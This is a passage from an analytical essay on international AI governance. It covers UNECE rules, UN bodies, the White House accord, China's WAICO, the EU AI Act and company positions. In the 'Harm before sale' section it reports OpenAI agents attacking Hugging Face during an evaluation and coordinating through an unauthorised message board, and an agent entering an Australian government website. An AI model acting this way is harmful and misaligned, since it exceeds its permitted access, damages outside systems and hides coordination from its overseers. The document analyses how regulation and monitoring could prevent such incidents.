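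A treaty among willing states would also protect its members less from frontier AI than from landmines. A country that clears its mines makes its own fields safer, whatever Russia does. If Norway and Kenya agreed not to build dangerous models, an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could still break into their hospitals' computer systems. Both countries have more power over AI products, which they can keep off their own markets.

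## What the cases share and why states and companies disagree

The eight cases range from toy bears to AI that might escape its makers' control. They also differ in when the rules take effect, how states decide and who could check the result.

| Case | What it regulates | Stage | Legal force | Decision rule | Main objectors | Means of checking | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
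| UNECE declaration on embedded AI | Products with upgradeable AI | Design, sale, updates | Voluntary | Working party adopts; agencies choose to sign | None known | Maker's declaration, outside tests, audits | Few or no known signatories |
| Automated vehicles | Automated driving systems | Design, approval, use | No. 185 binds states that apply it; GTR No. 26 is a model | Qualified majority with opt-out; consensus for the GTR | None in the vote | Type approval, company audits, incident reports | No. 185 probably in force from 30 January 2027 |
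| Consumer safety principles | Consumer products in general | Design, sale, recall | Recommendation | Majority vote | United States, Israel, Paraguay | National regulators | In their first year |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing; they assess and discuss AI | All stages, except military uses | Resolution that creates two bodies | Consensus, later votes | United States, Paraguay | Review of existing research | Both at work |
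| Treaty on AGI | The most capable models | Research and training | Would bind its parties | Each state decides whether to join | United States | Chip counts, inspections or audits | No negotiations |
| AI institution and risk framework | Frontier models | Mainly before release | Framework voluntary; institution undecided | Undecided | United States | Independent evaluation | No known draft resolution |
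| Security Council | Threats to the peace | Mostly after an incident | Could bind every state | Nine votes and no veto | United States; Russia in part | Reports to a committee, if it copied resolution 1540 | Meetings only |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets | Development and use | Undecided | Consensus | Russia, United States, Israel | None agreed | Talks until 2028 |

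### What goes with agreement

Governments sometimes accept binding rules and oppose non-binding texts. No state voted against UN Regulation No. 185, which can keep a driverless taxi off the road in any country that applies it. Fifty-seven states opposed Russia's November draft on the UN's role in AI, even though it would not be binding.

The decision rule also only partly explains the outcomes. The weapons talks failed under consensus, but GTR No. 26 needed consensus too, and neither the United States nor China blocked it. A consensus rule stops a text only when some government wants to stop it and is willing to take the blame. Voting still helps in some cases. Three states opposed the consumer safety principles, and any one of them could have blocked the principles under the consensus rule used in the weapons talks.

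Commercial interest fits the pattern better. Carmakers asked for common rules because they needed foreign approvals. UNECE's arrangement for embedded AI also promised cheaper access to foreign markets, but regulators were slow to sign it, perhaps because a toy company can sell its toys without it.

It also seems to help if an authority can examine what it regulates and if no army depends on the technology. A taxi meets both conditions, but an autonomous drone meets neither, because its owner can change the software overnight and generals want such drones. Outside testers can examine a frontier model if the company cooperates, but armed forces have begun to use these models.

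The cases differ in too many ways to prove a cause. Cars have an industry that wants rules, a treaty from 1958, test tracks and little military value. Autonomous weapons differ on almost all of these points, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The eight cases are also few and deliberately chosen, and adding a ninth could change the conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, bans weapons that armies had stockpiled in huge quantities, yet negotiators wrote it under a consensus rule, its inspectors visit private chemical plants, and nearly every state has joined. But many generals had lost interest in chemical weapons by then, while they are still interested in AI.

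### The United States and the White House accord

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has stated the American position in similar words for over a year. At the Security Council in September 2025, he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the Council a year later that a good future "will not be secured by a global regulator". He said Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and advised other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

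One principled objection to giving the UN authority over AI is that voters cannot remove the General Assembly, as they can a legislature that writes bad AI rules, and that a dictatorship has the same vote there as a democracy. When the United States opposed the appointment of the Scientific Panel, its delegate said the country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

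The position also suits American exporters. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2025 presidential order that aims to have other countries adopt American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". That aim fits poorly with telling each country to write its own rules. A hospital that uses an American model also adopts the American company's decisions about which questions the model should refuse. In February 2026, at a session in India on American AI exports, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports his argument that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, without waiting to become self-sufficient.

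Commercial interest cannot explain everything, because American companies also led the field in 2024, when the Biden administration drafted the Assembly's first AI resolution. That July the administration also supported China's resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. The United States gave up little by backing either resolution, but the change since then probably has more to do with the new president than with commercial changes.

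Trump's government does accept some checks on AI companies if Americans run them. On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios addressed the Council, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers:

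- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Companies are also to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

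Much of this resembles what Guterres and the Nordic leaders want, especially the outside evaluation. The disagreement is therefore largely about who sets the rules and who sees the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides no common auditor or single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor who reports to the company's own board, and governments such as Kenya's or Australia's might never see the report.

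The accord commits its signatories to particular actions but sets no penalty for failing to take them. American authorities can pursue companies for deceiving the public, so a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might still face legal action. The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they didn't propose when.

An executive order issued the same day could make international talks more confusing. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, and it called for a proposed federal definition by 28 November, 60 days later. If American officials use the term for systems as simple as spam filters, a treaty to ban superintelligence will need to use a different term or define this one carefully.

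### China, the UN and a new organisation in Shanghai

China presents itself as the defender of the UN's role. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "sovereign equality" first among its principles for AI and calls the UN the main channel for governing it. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He accused unnamed powers of using monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

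These principles also serve China's interests. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and since 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means to make them. It justifies the chip controls on national security grounds. One of China's principles is to resist "overstretching" the concept of national security, and if the UN endorsed it, China could cite it against the controls. Fu's appeal for open-source AI helps poorer countries, but also Chinese companies that give their models away and want foreign programmers to build on them.

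China has meanwhile founded an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries.

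The number of founding members later rose to 38, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement itself took effect on the same date, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet or Russia has joined early.

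WAICO mainly offers practical help. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The founding agreement also aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but China has not announced any plan to have inspectors visit laboratories.

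Basing WAICO in Shanghai is hard to reconcile with the claim that the UN is the main channel, because China will have much more influence over WAICO than over the General Assembly. Guterres nevertheless attended the signing, and KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. WAICO could do useful work on training without weakening the UN, but it would be more of a rival if it set technical standards that its members preferred to the UN's.

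China says less about what it would accept for itself. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Fu wanted technology giants to accept regulation by law. Neither statement commits China to letting foreign evaluators test its models before release, and China could easily cite "sovereign equality" as a reason to refuse.

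### The European Union's law and its procedural objections

The EU has done more than either of them to bind companies. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

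Europe had less to lose by passing such a law. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so foreign companies bear much of the cost of complying. International rules close to the EU's would also keep European companies from being put at a disadvantage. But the law also applies to France's Mistral AI, and by ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU took on human rights duties that have little commercial value. Europe's concern for rights is therefore probably sincere, even if it has less to lose by acting on that concern than California would.

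The calculation could change if Europe catches up, because France might be less enthusiastic about foreign auditors if it had a leading developer of its own. President Macron told the General Assembly in September that France intends to take part in the race to build frontier models. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and to be able to audit the models it uses, so that it doesn't have to depend on "a handful of private actors", as Global Times reported.

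The EU objected to Russia's November draft on procedural grounds, mainly that it would prejudge a separate UN process. Procedure matters to the EU because its members have only 27 of the Assembly's 193 votes, and developing countries can easily outvote them. The EU also wants scientists, companies and campaign groups to take part, which they can do only if states agree on rules that admit them. However, a government that urgently wants computing power and training may see a dispute about which meeting comes first as an excuse for delay.

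### Access and a voice

Developing countries ask for access to AI and a role in writing its rules. In August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, according to the United Nations. In the November 2026 debate, Cuba said these countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as using it, EconoTimes reports.

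A country with almost no AI chips has reasons of both self-interest and principle to want change. It wants cheaper access to chips, and it can fairly complain if a system built elsewhere can break into its banks while it has no say in the safeguards. These two demands can conflict. A treaty that limited large training runs would better protect such a country and perhaps give it a vote, but it might also restrict the chips the country hoped to buy.

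The group's members take different positions. President Lula of Brazil told the Assembly that not regulating big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Brazil joined WAICO and voted for Russia's draft. Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic appeal for control of frontier models. Paraguay voted with the United States against appointing the Panel's members.

These countries have more bargaining power than their share of the world's chips suggests. The United States wants them to buy its technology, China offers them training, and Guterres has proposed a fund for them. A government can accept all three and could ask each supplier for something in return, such as test results in the country's own languages. So far the big powers have competed mostly to provide AI and much less to prove that it is safe.

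### Companies for and against a slowdown

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, and OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dismissed Anthropic's warnings in June 2025, saying he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said about AI. Huang argued that companies develop AI safely by doing it in the open.

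| Company | Slow the industry down? | Main requests for international cooperation | Signed in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Narrow bans, verification between states, common tests, incident notices | White House accord, Paris Call |
| OpenAI | Yes | Common standards, incident reports, secure warning channels | White House accord, Paris Call |
| Meta | No | None known | White House accord |
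| Nvidia | No | None known | White House accord |

Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. A slowdown would help the leading companies keep their lead and give them time to fix safety problems that have already embarrassed them. Meta's models have mostly trailed theirs, so a pause could keep it behind. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, and a limit on large training runs would cut its sales. Government restrictions have already hurt its business. InfoCom cites Nvidia's annual report, which states that by the end of its 2026 financial year the company was effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing, and that this had helped its competitors build up their own customers and developers.

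When a company acts against its own interests, that is better evidence of principle than a speech. Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed development on its own in the past because of safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Slowing down must have put OpenAI at some disadvantage, but it also has legal reasons to be careful, because it is under investigation for its agents' behaviour. Amodei's promise to slow down as much as necessary is harder to assess, because Anthropic would decide what is necessary.

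The companies also disagree about facts. Amodei told the Council that if progress continued for a year or two, perhaps less, AI would amount to a "country of geniuses" in data centres. Anyone who believes this will think rules are already late. Trump mocked people who say AI could "kill us all", and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face complained that science-fiction images in AI coverage frighten the public needlessly. Someone who expects slow and uneven progress can oppose a slowdown in good faith.

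Altman and Amodei mostly want shared measurements and information from an international body, and they look to national governments for rules with penalties. Altman wants standards to come from democratic processes and from governments accountable to their people, which would exclude many UN members. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill in 2025 before the legislature passed it. An American law would slow the main American developers together, but their Chinese competitors could continue, so a company that wants a slowdown also has a commercial reason to want verification between countries.

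Amodei's proposal for verification goes furthest, since states could hardly check each other's commitments without some access to sites such as Anthropic's data centres. But no company in the table has promised to admit inspectors chosen by an international body.

Meta accepted the American accord but rejected a European code on much the same subject. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal. In July 2025 Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signing the code is a stronger commitment than signing the accord, because the AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not.

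### Harm before sale

Product rules give an authority power over a maker that wants to sell something. Under these rules, a developer that keeps a model in its own data centre does not need to apply for approval, even though the model may escape during a test or someone may steal it.

Many AI laws leave this stage unregulated to protect research. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public.

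Supporters of regulation can reply that legislators could make duties begin earlier. They have done so for medicines, where a company generally needs permission to test a new drug on people, long before it can sell it. Some AI duties also begin before a model is released. A company that plans to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the Act's compute threshold, even if the model is still in training. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to describe publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to send the state government summaries of their risk assessments.

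The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of this reply, because the agents attacked during an evaluation. A rule that applied only when OpenAI sold them would not have covered the attack.

Suppose the law had required OpenAI to isolate the test from the internet and have an outside engineer confirm this before it began. The engineer might have found the weak point. But the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, and they might have used a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the engineer knew about. A second duty, to watch the agents throughout and stop the test if they left the permitted area, would have given OpenAI another chance to prevent the attack. The Center on International Cooperation describes how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. An alert monitor could have noticed this before the attack.

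A duty to report would have helped much less. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack. It is also doubtful that the incident would have counted, because the law covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied, but lawyers could dispute that at length.

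The reply holds up fairly well, because duties can begin before sale and two of them might have prevented this attack or cut it short. These duties would have to cover testing as well as release, and someone outside the company would have to check compliance during the test.

The harder question is which government could impose them. Any country can examine a taxi at its border, but the United States has by far the most direct power over a test in an American data centre. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June, but Australia could not have ordered an inspection at an American data centre. It could threaten to keep OpenAI's products off the Australian market, but that market is a small part of the company's business. This explains much of the disagreement over an international institution. Countries without frontier developers need one to have any say over the most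 dangerous stage of development, while the United States and China already have that power at home and would have to share it.
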